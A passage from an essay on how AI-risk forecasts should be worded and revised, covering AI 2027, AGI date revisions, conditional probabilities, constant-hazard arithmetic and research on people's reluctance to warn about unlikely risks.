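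The AI Futures Project's list of past forecasts is a good model for recording revisions. It shows Kokotajlo's median date for AGI as about 2070 in 2018, 2027 in late 2022, and the end of 2030 in January 2026. It gives sources and often reasons. The team reconstructed some of the early dates from other forecasts and marks them as uncertain. The list would have prevented more confusion if it had been on the front page of *AI 2027* from the start.

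### What careful wording costs

The full forecast is much duller than a story in which AI takes over the world month by month. This is a serious drawback, because a warning that nobody reads can't help anyone. *AI 2027* reached far more readers than a table would have, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a forum post about an online experiment with AI risk stories, recommends vivid writing.

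Attention doesn't always lead to action. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* got brief media attention, while the fast, accelerating progress it described felt unrealistic to many people. A forecaster can also publish a vivid story beside the forecast, if the story has its own probability. The 4 percent loss in reposts that Stavrova and colleagues found seems worth accepting for wording that remains accurate after the date passes.

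Each condition makes a forecast more precise, but also gives the forecaster another excuse if it seems wrong. If a forecast has five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding, all five will hold only about a third of the time. Critics would be right to call such a forecast nearly unfalsifiable. A single probability with no conditions is no better, because readers can't see what the forecaster guessed governments would do. One or two conditions plus an overall probability is a reasonable compromise, since the overall probability can be scored whether or not the conditions hold.

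Frequent revisions can make a forecaster seem to be backing down, even when they have learned nothing new. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The median arrival date is then always about six and a half years away, so it moves one year later with every year that AGI doesn't arrive, and newspapers could report a "delay" each time.

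A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent a year gives ten years without one only a 35 percent chance, compared with 90 percent for a forecaster who says 1 percent a year. After ten such years, the first forecaster should therefore lower the yearly figure as well as move the predicted date. Anyone revising a forecast should state how much of the change comes from time passing and how much from new evidence.

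Fear of looking foolish may also keep people from warning at all. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn about large but unlikely risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. Stating a low probability at the start might reduce that blame, but only if critics quote it when the forecast date passes.
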